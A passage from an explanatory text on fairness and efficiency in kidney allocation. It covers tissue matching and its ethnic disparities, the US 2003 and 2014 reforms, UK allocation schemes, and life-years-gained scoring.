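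In kidney exchange, the total benefit lost by favoring fair allocations depends on the setting. *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (2017) mentions early work by Alvin Roth and colleagues in which this loss could be large. A later study by Dickerson and colleagues found only a small loss in the standard model. The estimated loss also depends on the predictions used to calculate it. If the predictive model underestimates B's gains, the estimated loss from helping B is too large, and the true loss may be zero or even negative.

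Officials can plot the whole trade-off between total benefit and each group's share, instead of reporting a single figure for the loss. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues did this for a simulated scheme that pays for defendants' rides to court. Black residents of the simulated city live further from the court, so their rides cost more. With $10,000 to spend, the scheme gets at most 730 extra people to court and gives about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half the rides lowers the maximum to 710. The curve doesn't show which split is right, but it lets people debate a difference of 20 court appearances rather than fairness in general.

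**Equity weights** build the compromise into the formula, by multiplying each patient's gain by a weight *w* for their group:

*maximise Σ wᵢ (Wᵢ − Nᵢ)*

If A's weight stays at 1, any weight for B between about 1.17 and 1.6 gives five organs to each group on the spread-out list. On the bunched list, a weight of 1.15 for B leaves all ten organs with A, 1.3 splits them evenly, and 1.5 gives all ten to B. Small changes in a weight can therefore have no effect or a large one, so officials would need to simulate a weight's effect on a real list before choosing it.

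Critics can object that a weight of 1.3 values a year of one person's life above a year of another's. Every formula has weights, including a plain life-years rule, which sets them all to 1. But a weight of 1 has a justification that 1.3 lacks, since it treats each year alike. Whoever proposes 1.3 has to explain why it isn't 1.2 or 1.4. Weights for race also face a legal obstacle in the US, where, as Corbett-Davies and Goel explain, courts treat government decisions based explicitly on race as presumptively suspect. Designers can attach the weight to something else, such as a blood group that is hard to match or a long wait, but this helps a disadvantaged group only to the extent that its members share that trait.

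## Matching kidneys by tissue type

Long before anyone ranked patients with survival models, transplant services got more years out of each kidney by giving it to a patient whose tissue type resembled the donor's. Priority for good matches has favoured White patients in the US and the UK, and both have reduced it.

### Counting mismatches

Doctors compare donor and patient on three families of HLA protein, called A, B and DR. A person inherits one type in each family from each parent, and so has up to six. A mismatch is a type that the donor has and the patient lacks. Suppose the donor has A1, A2, B7, B8, DR1 and DR4, while the patient has A1, A3, B7, B8, and DR4 from both parents. The patient lacks the donor's A2 and DR1, so there is one A mismatch, no B mismatches and one DR mismatch, which doctors write as 1-0-1. The patient's A3 doesn't count, because the donor's kidney doesn't carry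 it. A perfect match is 0-0-0 and the worst possible is 2-2-2.

Inheriting DR4 twice puts this patient at a disadvantage because most donors have two different DR types, and at least one will be foreign to someone who has only one. According to slides by Watson (2016), UK patients who had inherited the same type twice in all three families waited a median of 888 days for a kidney, compared with 570 days for patients with two different types in every family.

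A mismatch shortens the life of a graft because the immune system can learn, over months or years, to recognise the foreign type and make antibodies against it. The effect is smaller now that doctors have better drugs to prevent rejection, but it has not gone away. Ali, Briggs and Krishnan (2026), in *HLA‐DR Matching in Kidney Transplantation*, analysed 25,094 UK transplants from deceased donors between 2008 and 2020. Over ten years, the failure rate was 13% higher for grafts with one DR mismatch than for grafts with none, and 17% higher for grafts with two. Over the first five years, one B mismatch raised the failure rate by 16% and two raised it by 24%, but at ten years the difference was no longer statistically significant.

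The UK sorts these combinations into four levels. Level 1 is a perfect match, and level 4 covers any kidney with two DR mismatches, or with one DR and two B mismatches. Ali and colleagues found that level 2 grafts lasted as long as perfect matches, while level 3 grafts failed at a 13% higher rate and level 4 grafts at a 19% higher rate. Avoiding levels 3 and 4 therefore seems to matter more than finding a perfect match.

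### Why the matches go to the majority

HLA types differ in frequency between ethnic groups, so matching favours patients from the group that supplies most of the donors. Suppose for simplicity that everyone has one of three tissue types, X, Y or Z, and that the majority group supplies 90% of donors.

| Type | Share of majority | Share of minority | Share of donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 20% | 56% |
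| Y | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Z | 10% | 50% | 14% |

The waiting list has 50 patients from each group, and each kidney goes by lottery to a patient with the donor's tissue type. Thirty majority patients and ten minority patients have type X, so the majority gets three-quarters of the X kidneys. The two groups split the Y kidneys evenly. The minority gets five-sixths of the Z kidneys, but few kidneys are type Z. Out of every 100 kidneys, about 59 go to the majority and 41 to the minority. If each group supplied half of the donors, the same rule would give each group 50.

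The relative gap grows quickly as matching requirements become stricter. In this example, a random donor has the right type for 44% of majority patients and 27% of minority patients. If a match required agreement in three independent families, each with the same frequencies, those chances would fall to 8.5% and 2.0%, and a majority patient would be about four times as likely to match.

Black Americans donated organs at the same rate as White Americans in the early 2000s, according to California Healthline's *Revision to Organ Donor Match Criteria Allows More African Americans To Receive*. But they had an unusually wide variety of HLA types, which made an exact match much harder to find.

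### The American change of 2003

Until May 2003, US rules put patients with a perfect match first and then favoured those with the fewest B and DR mismatches. UNOS, which ran the allocation system, was considering whether to stop counting B mismatches and asked a team led by John Roberts, a surgeon at the University of California, San Francisco, to estimate the effects. The team presented its results privately to the UNOS kidney committee in 2003 and published them in the New England Journal of Medicine in February 2004, after the rule had changed.

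Roberts, Wolfe and Bragg‐Gresham fitted survival models to patient records to predict the time from joining the waiting list to getting a transplant, rather than simulating the list kidney by kidney. HealthDay's *Kidney Transplants Are More Equal Opportunity* reports that the study covered more than 70,000 patients, all listed between 1994 and 1997. One model estimated how quickly each racial group received kidneys under the existing rule, and another estimated how quickly each would have received them if every group had had the same mix of B and DR types. Comparing the two showed how much of the gap between groups came from matching. A separate model related mismatches to graft failure.

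Roberts and colleagues estimated that dropping HLA-B matching and keeping HLA-DR matching would reduce transplants for White patients by 4.0%, or 166 a year, and increase them for non-White patients by 6.3%. The rate of graft loss would rise by 2.0%, so about 102 grafts would fail for every 100 that would have failed under the old rule. If the number of kidneys stayed the same, these figures imply that the non-White share of transplants would rise from about 39% to 41%. This gain is modest and the loss is small, but the loss is measured in grafts, not life-years.

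A gap between Black and White patients remained after the change. The Hospitalist reported on a study by a Dr Hall of Johns Hopkins Hospital, who could not identify the cause and suggested comparing transplant centres one by one. Later reforms, especially the new allocation system of 2014, make it hard to isolate the effect of the 2003 decision. *United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) Database Analysis of Factors Associated With* reports that studies made after the successive changes found smaller disparities but not equality, though it also cites a recent analysis in which Black and White candidates received kidneys at equal rates.

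The US kept its priority for perfect matches. Keith and Lessmann (2026), in *Should the Current Zero HLA ABDR-Mismatch Priority in Kidney Allocation System Continue?*, examined 122,951 adult transplants between December 2014 and February 2024, of which 6,228 went to patients with this priority. White patients made up 63.7% of the recipients with priority and 33.4% of the others, while Black patients made up 10.6% and 36.6%. About 9% of the White recipients in the study got their kidney through this priority, compared with 1.5% of the Black recipients and 1.9% of the Asian recipients.

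After adjustment for differences between the patients, 67% of the perfectly matched grafts were still working at seven years, compared with 65% of the rest, and the patients lived equally long. At that rate, one more graft would still be working at seven years for every fifty kidneys given to perfect matches. The adjustment removed about half of the raw advantage, partly because the matched patients had spent less time on dialysis (a median of 1.9 years against 3.9), and time on dialysis itself reduces survival. Keith and Lessmann also found that the priority for perfect matches sent 1,441 kidneys from blood group O donors to patients with other blood groups, which left fewer for O patients. They want the priority abolished. Their comparison is observational, so unmeasured differences between the patients may remain, but these would probably have made the matched group's results look better,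 so the true gain may be even smaller.

### Rare types and waiting times in the UK

The UK started with stricter matching rules. Under its 1989 scheme, one kidney from each donor went to a perfectly or almost perfectly matched patient anywhere in the country, if there was one, and the local centre kept the other. A 1998 scheme extended this and raised the share of perfect matches among adult transplants from 7% to 16%. Watson, Johnson and Mumford (2020) acknowledge in *Overview of the Evolution of the UK Kidney Allocation Schemes* that emphasising matching was inequitable for ethnic minorities whose HLA types were poorly represented among donors.

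The 2006 scheme dealt with this partly by changing what counted as a match. If fewer than 2% of the population had a type, the software treated it as a more common type that tends to react with the same antibodies. For example, DR9 counted as DR4, which is found in 20% of donors, and B53 counted as B5, which is found in 5%. The scheme still ranked perfect matches first, but it also gave patients a point for every day on the list, extra points if they had inherited the same B or DR type twice, and more weight for matching if they were younger.

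About 12% of transplants under the 2006 scheme relied on this treatment of rare types. The share of transplants going to ethnic minority patients rose from 17% to 20%, and after three years the share of people on the list who had waited more than five years had fallen from 17% to 8%. However, a DR4 kidney is still partly foreign to a DR9 patient, even when the software counts it as a match. According to Watson's slides, the patient may become sensitised, developing antibodies against common HLA types, and then wait longer for their next kidney.

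Under the scheme introduced in September 2019, the top tier consists of the 10% of patients who are hardest to match and anyone who has waited more than seven years. A perfect match earns points but no longer gives automatic priority. The software is also designed to pair kidneys likely to last with patients likely to live long. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Kidney Offering Scheme*, waiting time now runs from the start of dialysis if that came before listing, so patients whose doctors listed them late no longer lose credit for those earlier months.

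NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Ethnicity Differences in Organ Donation and Transplantation* for 2024/25 gives the median wait of adult kidney patients by the years in which they joined the list. The ratios in the last two columns are calculated from its figures.

| Joined the list | White (days) | Asian (days) | Black (days) | Asian ÷ White | Black ÷ White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
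| 2007–11 | 1,047 | 1,363 | 1,330 | 1.30 | 1.27 |
| 2013–17 | 573 | 743 | 900 | 1.30 | 1.57 |
| 2018–22 | 463 | 592 | 560 | 1.28 | 1.21 |

Waiting times for all groups are now less than half what they were fifteen years ago. The gap with White patients has shrunk from 316 to 129 days for Asian patients and from 283 to 97 days for Black patients. In proportion to White patients' waiting times, however, Asian patients' waits have hardly improved. Black patients' relative position worsened under the 2006 scheme, then improved sharply among those who joined the list around or after the 2019 reform. The timing suggests that the reform helped, although the pandemic disrupted transplantation in the same years.

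Tissue matching can't explain all of the remaining difference. The figures aren't adjusted for blood group, and group B, which is more common in South Asia, limits a patient to B and O donors. Also, 93% of deceased kidney donors in 2024/25 were White, while 35% of the patients on the kidney list belong to ethnic minorities.

The same year's transplants would pass a test of demographic parity, since minority patients received 37% of the kidneys from deceased donors. This was probably because more of them had been waiting a long time, which the scheme rewards. Among patients who joined the list in 2019/20, 14% of minority patients were still waiting five years later, compared with 8% of White patients. Minority patients were no more likely to have died on the list by then (7%, compared with 8% of White patients).

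The newest figures, published in July, are less encouraging. Asian patients wait an average of 648 days for a kidney, compared with 547 days for all UK patients, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *NHS figures show huge disparity between South Asian heritage patients waiting for* (2026). The average wait is 709 days for Asian children and 450 days for all children.

### Matching on finer detail

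The A, B and DR types described so far are *antigens*, broad categories that laboratories have used for decades. Genetic tests can now distinguish the *alleles*, or gene variants, within each category. Researchers know of 128 antigens in five HLA families and more than 30,000 alleles. Researchers can also count *eplets*, small patches on the surface of an HLA protein where antibodies attach. People with the same antigen may have different eplets, and people with different antigens may share most of their eplets, so the number of foreign eplets should predict rejection better than the number of foreign antigens.

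Ali and colleagues found that a DR mismatch raised the failure rate by 41% among Asian recipients, but they found no sign of harm among Black recipients. They suspect this is because antigens are coarse categories, so a Black patient and a White donor with the same DR antigen often have different alleles. If so, the UK's rules may be making Black patients wait for matches that bring them little benefit. However, the study included only 2,056 Black recipients, and the estimate for them was imprecise (mismatched grafts failed at 0.69 times the rate of matched ones, with a 95% interval from 0.43 to 1.11).

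Finer matching could also widen the gap, because it gives recipients more ways to differ from a mostly White donor pool. Peralta Clarke, de Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Effectiveness and Equity in Kidney Exchange Programs for Novel Compatibility Paradigms*, tested this by simulating a kidney exchange. They used American transplant records with detailed HLA data to create 990 incompatible pairs of recipients and donors. The pairs joined and left at random times over ten years, and every three months a program chose the best set of swaps among two or three pairs. They ran the simulation 100 times each for antigens, alleles and eplets.

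The program chose the swaps with the highest total score, where each transplant scored

*v × [1 + match score ÷ (990 × highest possible match score)]*

Here *v* is a weight for the patient's ethnic group, initially 1 for everyone. Even a perfect match adds only about 0.001 to a transplant's score, so the program first maximizes the number of transplants, then uses match quality to choose between sets of equal size. Gentry, Mankowski and colleagues had already proved in *Maximum Matchings in Graphs for Allocating Kidney Paired Donation* (2017) that weights can favour better matches in this way without reducing the number of transplants.

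| Share of patients who got a kidney | Antigens | Alleles | Eplets | Eplets, with group weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 69.9% | 70.4% | 68.4% | 65.2% |
| Black | 63.6% | 63.5% | 63.2% | 64.7% |
| Latino | 62.2% | 61.4% | 59.1% | 64.3% |
| Asian | 62.7% | 53.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| All patients | 67.2% | 66.7% | 65.2% | 64.9% |

White patients did best under all three methods. Switching to allele or eplet matching hardly changed Black patients' chances but lowered Asian patients' chances by about nine percentage points. The Asian patients who did get a kidney through eplet matching were much better matched. Their average eplet score rose from 84.8 to 92.6 out of a possible 138, about twice the improvement in any other large group. The study measured matches and not graft survival, so it does not show whether the extra years for these patients would make up for the years lost by the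 Asian patients who went without a kidney.

To close the gap, Peralta Clarke and colleagues raised the weight of whichever group was doing worst, in steps of 0.001, until the groups' chances were nearly equal. With eplets, the weights needed were 1.001 for Black patients, 1.002 for Latino patients and 1.004 for Asian patients. Weights this small are enough because they only have to outweigh the tiny bonus for match quality. The program would have to match 250 extra Asian patients in one round before their bonuses outweighed one lost transplant, and only about 55 Asian patients joined in ten years. Total transplants barely changed. White patients' chances fell by about three percentage points, and the groups that gained received slightly worse matches on average.

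The remedy is elegant, but the numbers won't carry over to a real programme, as Peralta Clarke and colleagues acknowledge. The pairs were artificial, and the researchers had to infer some of the alleles statistically, using ethnicity as a guide. Every run also used the same few dozen Asian patients, so repeating the simulation 100 times shows how much the results depend on chance arrivals, but not how another group of Asian patients would fare.

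Finer data could help minority patients more directly if doctors used it to look for donors for them. Bekbolsynov, Mierzejewska and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Access to HLA-Matched Kidney Transplants for African American Patients*, scored 65,040 American donor and recipient pairs by how strongly the chemical differences between their HLA proteins would be expected to provoke the immune system. They aimed to identify kidneys with a low risk of rejection for Black patients, whose grafts fail more often than other patients' do.

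### Sparing a repeat transplant

People who want to keep priority for matching also have a fairness argument. When a mismatched graft fails, the patient often develops antibodies against the donor's tissue types and others like them, so fewer kidneys are suitable the next time. *A Lifetime Versus a Graft Life Approach Redefines the Importance of HLA Matching* notes that abolishing matching might penalise sensitised patients and those who need another transplant, and gives this as the reason other countries have kept it. The American data support part of this argument, since 27% of the patients in Keith and Lessmann's perfectly matched group had received an earlier transplant, compared with 12% of the others.

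A failed graft may also do more harm to minority patients, because they may find it harder to get a second kidney. Pippias (2026), in *Inequalities in outcomes after kidney transplant failure in the UK*, followed 5,447 adults whose transplants failed between 2012 and 2021. Only 5.2% received another transplant without first going on dialysis, and Black and Asian patients were less likely to do so than White patients, with relative risk ratios of 0.41 and 0.57.

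The argument is a weak defence of the American priority for perfect matches, because hardly any Black or Asian patients benefit from that priority. Waiting longer for a better match also means more years on dialysis, which shorten survival after the transplant. Minority patients may not think a better match is worth the wait. *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?* describes preference surveys in which closeness of match mattered to healthcare workers and to other patients but had no significant influence on the choices of ethnic minority patients.

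The argument for matching is much stronger for young patients. A 20-year-old will probably outlive a first graft and may need two or three, while many older recipients die with a working kidney. Kim, Fuggle and Marks (2019), in *Does HLA matching matter in the modern era of renal transplantation?*, say that a child should ideally get a well-matched kidney before needing dialysis. UK schemes since 2006 have followed this reasoning and given matching more weight the younger the patient is. Under the 2006 scheme, the share of children who received a poorly matched kidney fell from 17% to 9%, while older patients could accept a wider range of donors.

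## Ranking US kidney patients by years of life gained

Tissue matching saves years of life indirectly, by making grafts last longer. From 2004, the kidney committee of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network worked on a more direct plan, which was to predict how many years of life each patient would gain from a particular kidney and allocate kidneys largely by that prediction. The plan failed, and the rules that took effect in 2014 kept only part of it.

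### An early simulation

Zenios, Wein and Chertow (1999) had already simulated rules of this kind in *Evidence-based organ allocation*. Their model covered ten years of the kidney waiting list at one regional organisation, with patients' health, graft survival and quality of life changing over time. They compared four rules: first come, first transplanted; the points system that the US then used; a rule favouring patients whose characteristics predicted long survival; and a "distributive efficiency" rule, designed to promote survival while also treating African American and other candidates equitably.

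Quality-adjusted life expectancy, which counts a year in poor health as less than a full year, rose from 32.7 months under the points system to 33.9 months under the distributive rule. The share of patients who got a kidney rose from 45% to 61%, and equity by race, sex and age improved. The median wait among patients who got a kidney fell from 16.3 to 6.6 months, though a rule can shorten that median by passing over the people who have waited longest.

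So the points system of the 1990s was both wasteful and unfair, and another rule could have saved more years of life while being fairer. Measuring how many years of life are lost for fairness would require comparing the distributive rule with the rule based on survival alone.

### Calculating the gain

The network's committee began with problems in the existing rules, which ranked adults mostly by time on the list. According to OPTN's consultation paper *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008), kidneys likely to last a long time often went to people unlikely to live that long. The most common reason for losing a graft had become the patient's death while the kidney still worked. Patients expected to live a long time sometimes accepted a poorer kidney to shorten their wait, and might later need another.

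The committee's measure was Life Years From Transplant, or LYFT. For one patient and one kidney,

*LYFT = (G + 0.8 × F) − 0.8 × D*

Here *G* is the number of years the patient would live with a working graft, *F* the number on dialysis after the graft fails, and *D* the number the patient would live on dialysis without a transplant. The committee took the weight of 0.8 from studies in which patients reported a lower quality of life on dialysis than with a working graft.

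OPTN gives the example of a 55-year-old with diabetes who would live 4.0 years on dialysis and 7.6 years after a transplant, a plain gain of 3.6 years. If the graft worked for 5.6 years and the patient spent the last two back on dialysis (an assumed split), LYFT would be 5.6 + 1.6 − 3.2 = 4.0. The weight adds 0.2 × (*D* − *F*) to the plain gain, so it raises LYFT most for people who would live a long time on dialysis.

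Analysts estimated these years with Cox regressions, survival models that show how much each characteristic multiplies the risk of death. They fitted the models to records of people on the waiting list at five dates between 1988 and 2002 and people transplanted between 1997 and 2006. The models used seventeen characteristics of the patient, the donor and the match to estimate median survival time, the point by which half of similar patients would have died.

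The committee also tried counting only the first 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 years. Short horizons favoured patients who were doing badly on dialysis, while long ones favoured patients likely to live longer after surgery. The committee rejected a cut-off because kidney recipients live a relatively long time.

Ranking standard kidneys by LYFT alone gave more life-years than any other rule the committee examined. It also sharply cut the number of kidneys going to older patients. When the network presented that version in 2007, patients asked for a way to move up over time, and some people warned that patients with low scores might lose hope and stop dialysis. The 2008 version therefore mixed LYFT with time on dialysis:

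*Score = 0.8 × (1 − q) × LYFT + (0.8 × q + 0.2) × years on dialysis + 4 × s*

The donor index *q* runs from 0 for the kidneys likely to last longest to 1 for those likely to fail soonest. The last term, in which *s* is the share of donors whose tissue a patient's antibodies rule out, gives sensitised patients up to four points.

Suppose Dev would gain 10 years and has been on dialysis for one, while Erin would gain 4 and has been on dialysis for seven. Neither is sensitised. For the best kidney Dev scores 8.2 and Erin 4.6. For the worst, Dev scores 1 and Erin 7. They tie at 5.5 when *q* is 0.375, so Dev gets the better kidneys and Erin gets the rest. (In the real system each patient's LYFT would also change with the kidney.)

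Dialysis time had a weight of 20% even for the best kidneys. Without that weight, patients with very high scores could have expected an excellent kidney immediately and might have stopped looking for a living donor. Living-donor transplants among children had fallen after a 2005 rule gave children priority for kidneys from donors under 35.

### Who would have gained and lost

Analysts simulated more than 30 allocation rules for the committee. Under the score the committee chose, transplanting one year's kidneys would have added 51,589 years of life, 7% more than the 48,187 under the existing rules. The average gain per transplant would have risen from 5.3 years to 5.7.

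Recipients' total survival after surgery would have risen by 10,268 years, three times as much. Most of the difference is time that the new, healthier recipients would have lived on dialysis anyway.

| Share of transplants going to | Existing rules | Proposed score |
|---|---|---|
| Patients aged 18–34 | 12.9% | 21.6% |
| Patients aged 50–64 | 37.8% | 29.5% |
| Patients aged 65 and over | 12.2% | 8.5% |
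| Patients with diabetes, under 50 | 7% | 6% |
| Patients with diabetes, 50 and over | 20% | 12% |
| Black patients | 32.5% | 37.7% |
| Hispanic patients | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| White patients | 47.4% | 41.1% |

Older patients with diabetes would have lost 40% of their transplants, and patients over 65 about 30%. The committee wrote that it had checked the plan to make sure no group benefited at another's expense. But the number of kidneys is fixed, so any rule that moves them from one group to another benefits one at the other's expense. OPTN also reports that the losses for older patients were among the smallest of any rule that combined LYFT with dialysis time, which is a more defensible claim.

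### Race and survival on dialysis

The committee chose this rule partly because it would have increased transplants for racial and ethnic minorities, taken together, more than any other rule it considered. But the package also counted waiting from the start of dialysis instead of from listing, cut transplants between perfectly matched donors and patients from 11% of the total to under 2%, and let blood group B patients take kidneys from some A and AB donors. Each of these changes would help minority patients. OPTN does not report the effect of each change separately, so the table is poor evidence that ranking by life-years gained helps Black patients.

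The committee considered including patients' race in the LYFT model but left it out because centres might not record it consistently. It also left out sex and insurance status. For an average kidney, LYFT scores had similar distributions across racial groups, the two sexes and types of insurance. This does not show that the groups would gain equally, because a model that omits race will give similar scores to racial groups with similar ages, diagnoses and blood tests even if their actual gains differ.

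Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of transplant benefits with the U.S. Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients*, found that survival gains from a kidney transplant differed by race, sex and insurance type. One likely reason for the racial difference is that Black adults on dialysis in the US live longer on average than White adults on dialysis, at least among older patients. Years of life gained are calculated by subtracting expected survival on dialysis from expected survival with a transplant, so living longer on dialysis lowers a patient's score.

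Suppose a Black patient and a White patient would each live 13 years with a transplant, but without one the Black patient would live 7 years and the White patient 5. A transplant would then add 6 years for the Black patient and 8 for the White patient. A model that leaves out race, fitted to equal numbers of such patients, would predict 6 years on dialysis and a gain of 7 for each. By the standard of calibration, it overstates the Black patient's gain and understates the White patient's, each by a year. Adding race would correct the error and move the Black patient down the list because that patient would live longer on dialysis.

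Leaving race out therefore probably reduced the life-years gained, but it protected Black patients from a lower ranking. The loss may be smaller than the example suggests, because part of the survival difference may not be real.

Healthy White patients are more likely to leave dialysis early for a transplant, leaving sicker White patients on dialysis, so the records would understate how long White patients can live on dialysis. According to *Waiting-List and early posttransplant prognosis among ethnoracial groups*, most studies of race have followed patients after surgery, so there is less evidence about people on the waiting list than about recipients.

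### Fairness conditions as constraints

The committee had chosen its weights by simulating one candidate rule after another. In *Fairness, Efficiency, and Flexibility in Organ Allocation for Kidney Transplantation*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2013) presented a method for calculating them. A designer chooses the criteria that may earn points, such as dialysis time, and the fairness conditions, such as a minimum share of kidneys for each age group, race or diagnosis. The method then looks for the point system that adds the most life-years while meeting those conditions.

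It does this in two steps. The first uses past data, where every patient and kidney is known, to find the assignment that adds the most life-years within the conditions:

*maximise Σ bᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ, subject to Σ xᵢⱼ ≥ m_g for each group g*

Here *bᵢⱼ* is the gain if patient *i* gets kidney *j*, *xᵢⱼ* is 1 if that happens and 0 if not, and *m_g* is the minimum number of kidneys for group *g*. Each kidney can go to only one patient, and each patient can get only one kidney. For each group, the solution also gives the life-years lost by reserving one more kidney for that group. Adding this number to the gains of the group's members works like the equity weights described earlier, except that the data determine the size of the adjustment.

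The second step uses regression to estimate these adjusted gains from the permitted criteria. Race need not appear in the final formula. If a fairness condition protects a group that tends to have spent longer on dialysis, the regression gives dialysis time more points.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis tested the method with the policymakers' own data and simulation tools. Their point system used the same criteria as the network's proposal and met the same fairness conditions, but produced 8% more life-years. That would be about 4,100 years on OPTN's projected total, more than the proposal was expected to add. Relaxing some conditions raised the gain by as much as 30%.

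In this result, "equal fairness" means only that the conditions copied the shares that groups would have received under the proposal. Any unfairness in those shares carried over, and groups not listed in the conditions had no protection. The same LYFT predictions were used both to design the rule and to judge it, so if they were wrong, the 8% figure was too high.

### The case for favouring the young

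OPTN defended the age shifts by saying that age counted only as one of several signs of health. That is true of the formula, but younger patients still tended to score higher, and some supporters of the plan would say they should.

On the *fair-innings* argument, everyone has a claim to a normal span of life, perhaps 70 years. Someone who dies at 30 misses far more of that span than someone who dies at 68, so if two such patients would each gain ten years from a kidney, the younger one should get it. LYFT would rank them equally. If a 30-year-old with severe diabetes would gain 4 years and a healthy 60-year-old would gain 6, LYFT ranks the 60-year-old first, while the fair-innings argument supports giving the kidney to the 30-year-old.

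There is a good reason to treat age differently from race or sex: everybody who grows old was once young, so a rule that favours youth can still treat people equally over their whole lives. This reason is weaker for kidney failure, because most people who develop it do so in middle age or later and could never have used the priority when they were young. People who are already 65 when the rule changes are disadvantaged by it without having benefited. And a 65-year-old may want to go on living just as much as a 30-year-old does.

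Kerstein and Bognar (2010), in *Complete Lives in the Balance*, criticised the "complete lives" system of Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, which gives priority to people between about 15 and 40. They argued that it exposed its supporters to the charge of discriminating against children and had no method for weighing its principles when they conflict. The 2008 kidney score at least had explicit weights that were open to debate.

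### Law, opacity and weak prediction

The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 bars programmes that receive federal money from treating people differently because of age. It makes an exception when a programme uses age as a proxy for something it must measure but cannot easily measure directly. This exception plausibly covers a survival score that includes age among other medical facts, but the case for matching on age alone is weaker.

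The committee had considered giving each kidney to the patient closest in age to the donor. This would have added many life-years. But donors tend to be younger than patients, so older people would have had fewer chances of a transplant, and the rule did not account for illnesses such as diabetes. In 2011 the network suggested a partial version, in which most kidneys would go to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. It dropped the idea after federal civil rights officials objected.

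LYFT was also hard to follow. Patients can count their years on dialysis, but they could not work out a score that used seventeen characteristics and changed with every kidney. This was not a decisive objection, since US lung patients had been ranked by a complex survival score since 2005. But it mattered more because LYFT's predictions were unreliable. The model left out angina, stroke, disease of the leg arteries and earlier cancer, in some cases because the records were incomplete. A patient with heart disease could therefore score as high as an otherwise similar patient without it.

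A deeper problem identified in later research is that patients and surgeons choose which kidneys to accept. *Choices and Outcomes in Assignment Mechanisms* (Agarwal, Hodgson and Somaini, 2025) allowed for this by comparing similar patients who got different offers because of who happened to die nearby, which helps to isolate the effect of a transplant. Patients also turn down more offers where kidneys are plentiful, which helps to separate the effect of a patient's choosiness from that of the kidney.

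MIT's *How should we prioritize patients waiting for kidney transplants?* (2025) studied patients who were on the waiting list between 2000 and 2010 and followed their survival until February 2020. It found that the allocation rules of that period added 9.29 years per transplant, measured as the difference in median survival. A lottery would have added 7.54 years, and the best possible assignment 14.08. The old rules achieved about 27% of the possible improvement over a lottery.

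OPTN had estimated an average gain of 5.3 years under much the same rules. The two figures cover different patients and treat dialysis years differently, but a gap this wide warrants caution about ranking two individuals by a difference of a year or so.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that most of the possible improvement would come from giving kidneys to relatively healthy patients, who would live longer even without a transplant. A rule that maximises life-years would therefore often pass over the sickest people on the list. Older patients who were passed over would also lose years of life. According to *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years*, the projected gain for a set of example patients listed in 2020 ranged from 2.0 to 6.5 years.

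### The 2014 compromise

The system that took effect in December 2014 dropped LYFT. It gives each adult an Estimated Post-Transplant Survival score based on age, years on dialysis, whether the patient has diabetes, and whether they have had an organ transplant before. Patients with the best fifth of scores get priority for the fifth of kidneys likely to last longest.

For most other kidneys, patients get points mainly for waiting time and sensitisation. Waiting time runs from the start of dialysis, even if the patient joined the waiting list years later. The most sensitised patients, whose antibodies rule out nearly every donor, get about 202 points, equal to 202 years of waiting, whereas the 2008 plan would have given them four points.

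The new system included two features that the committee had rejected in 2008. The committee had turned down a plan to sort patients and kidneys into fifths, partly because a tiny difference in score could push someone into a lower group. It had also turned down ranking patients by survival after transplant, because that ignores how long they would live on dialysis. In terms of the three aims, the new score measures utility rather than benefit. Using the score for only a fifth of the kidneys limited the harm from both problems.

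The score puts people with diabetes at a disadvantage. After one year of dialysis, a 45-year-old with diabetes gets the same score as a 64-year-old without it. The National Academies noted that few patients with diabetes or an earlier transplant reach the top fifth, and that Black and Hispanic patients, who have diabetes more often, may benefit less from the priority given to the top fifth.

Each year on dialysis earns a patient a point in the general ranking but worsens their survival score. For a patient without diabetes, going from one year of dialysis to seven has about the same effect on that score as ageing nine years. A patient whose doctor was slow to refer them still gets credit in the general ranking for the years on dialysis before the referral, but may have lost the chance of getting one of the best kidneys.

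### After 2014

In the first months, more kidneys went to Black patients, people who had spent many years on dialysis and highly sensitised patients, while the share going to people over 65 fell. Part of this change came from clearing a backlog. The longer record is consistent with a modest lasting gain for Black patients. Keith and Lessmann's figures imply that Black and White patients each received about 35% of adult transplants between December 2014 and February 2024, whereas the 2008 simulation of the old rules gave Black patients 32.5% and White patients 47.4%.

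The fall in the White share is partly due to a changing waiting list. Between 2009 and 2019, the Hispanic share of candidates rose from 17.7% to 20.7% and the Asian share from 7.5% to 9.7%. In 2021 the network also replaced the old regional boundaries for allocation with a circle around the donor's hospital, so comparing the years before and after 2014 cannot isolate the effect of the survival score. One recent analysis found that Black and White candidates received kidneys at equal rates.

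After the reform, Black candidates whose antibodies rule out at least 80% of donors still had less access to a transplant than White candidates with the same limitation, while Hispanic candidates had similar access, according to the National Academies. Rural patients were less likely to get an organ. In areas with few patients in the top fifth for expected survival, long-lasting kidneys could go to people with shorter expected survival, which defeats the purpose of matching these kidneys to the patients expected to live longest.

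Centres also depart from the ranking. In *Characterization of Transplant Center Decisions to Allocate Kidneys to Candidates*, centres had passed over 48% of the 3,015 recipients at least once in favour of someone lower on the list. The figure was 51% for Black recipients, 53% for Asian recipients and 45% for White recipients. These percentages are raw, and they exclude passed-over candidates who never got a kidney.

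Other kidneys are not allocated through the ranking, because they go with a liver or a pancreas to a single patient. Ashlagi and Roth count 864 liver-kidney and 804 kidney-pancreas transplants from deceased donors in 2025. The patients who would otherwise have received these kidneys tended to be younger and more sensitised, and were more often from minority groups.

The next reform would replace the tiers with a composite allocation score, as the US did for lungs in March 2023. A patient just outside the best fifth would then lose a few points instead of the whole priority. The network has been designing such a score for kidneys, but the 2014 system was still in force in 2026, when Keith and Lessmann argued for ending its priority for perfect matches.

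## Letting survival models choose between two kidney patients

The American rules of 2014 use predicted survival for only a fifth of kidneys, and they calculate it from four facts about the patient. Researchers have since trained much more complex models on transplant records, and surgeons can already use some of them. According to *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025), US surgeons weighing a kidney offer have had a tool called UPAT since January 2023. It predicts how long the patient will wait for the next offer and the chance of surviving until then. A bigger step would be to let a model choose between patients near the top of the list.

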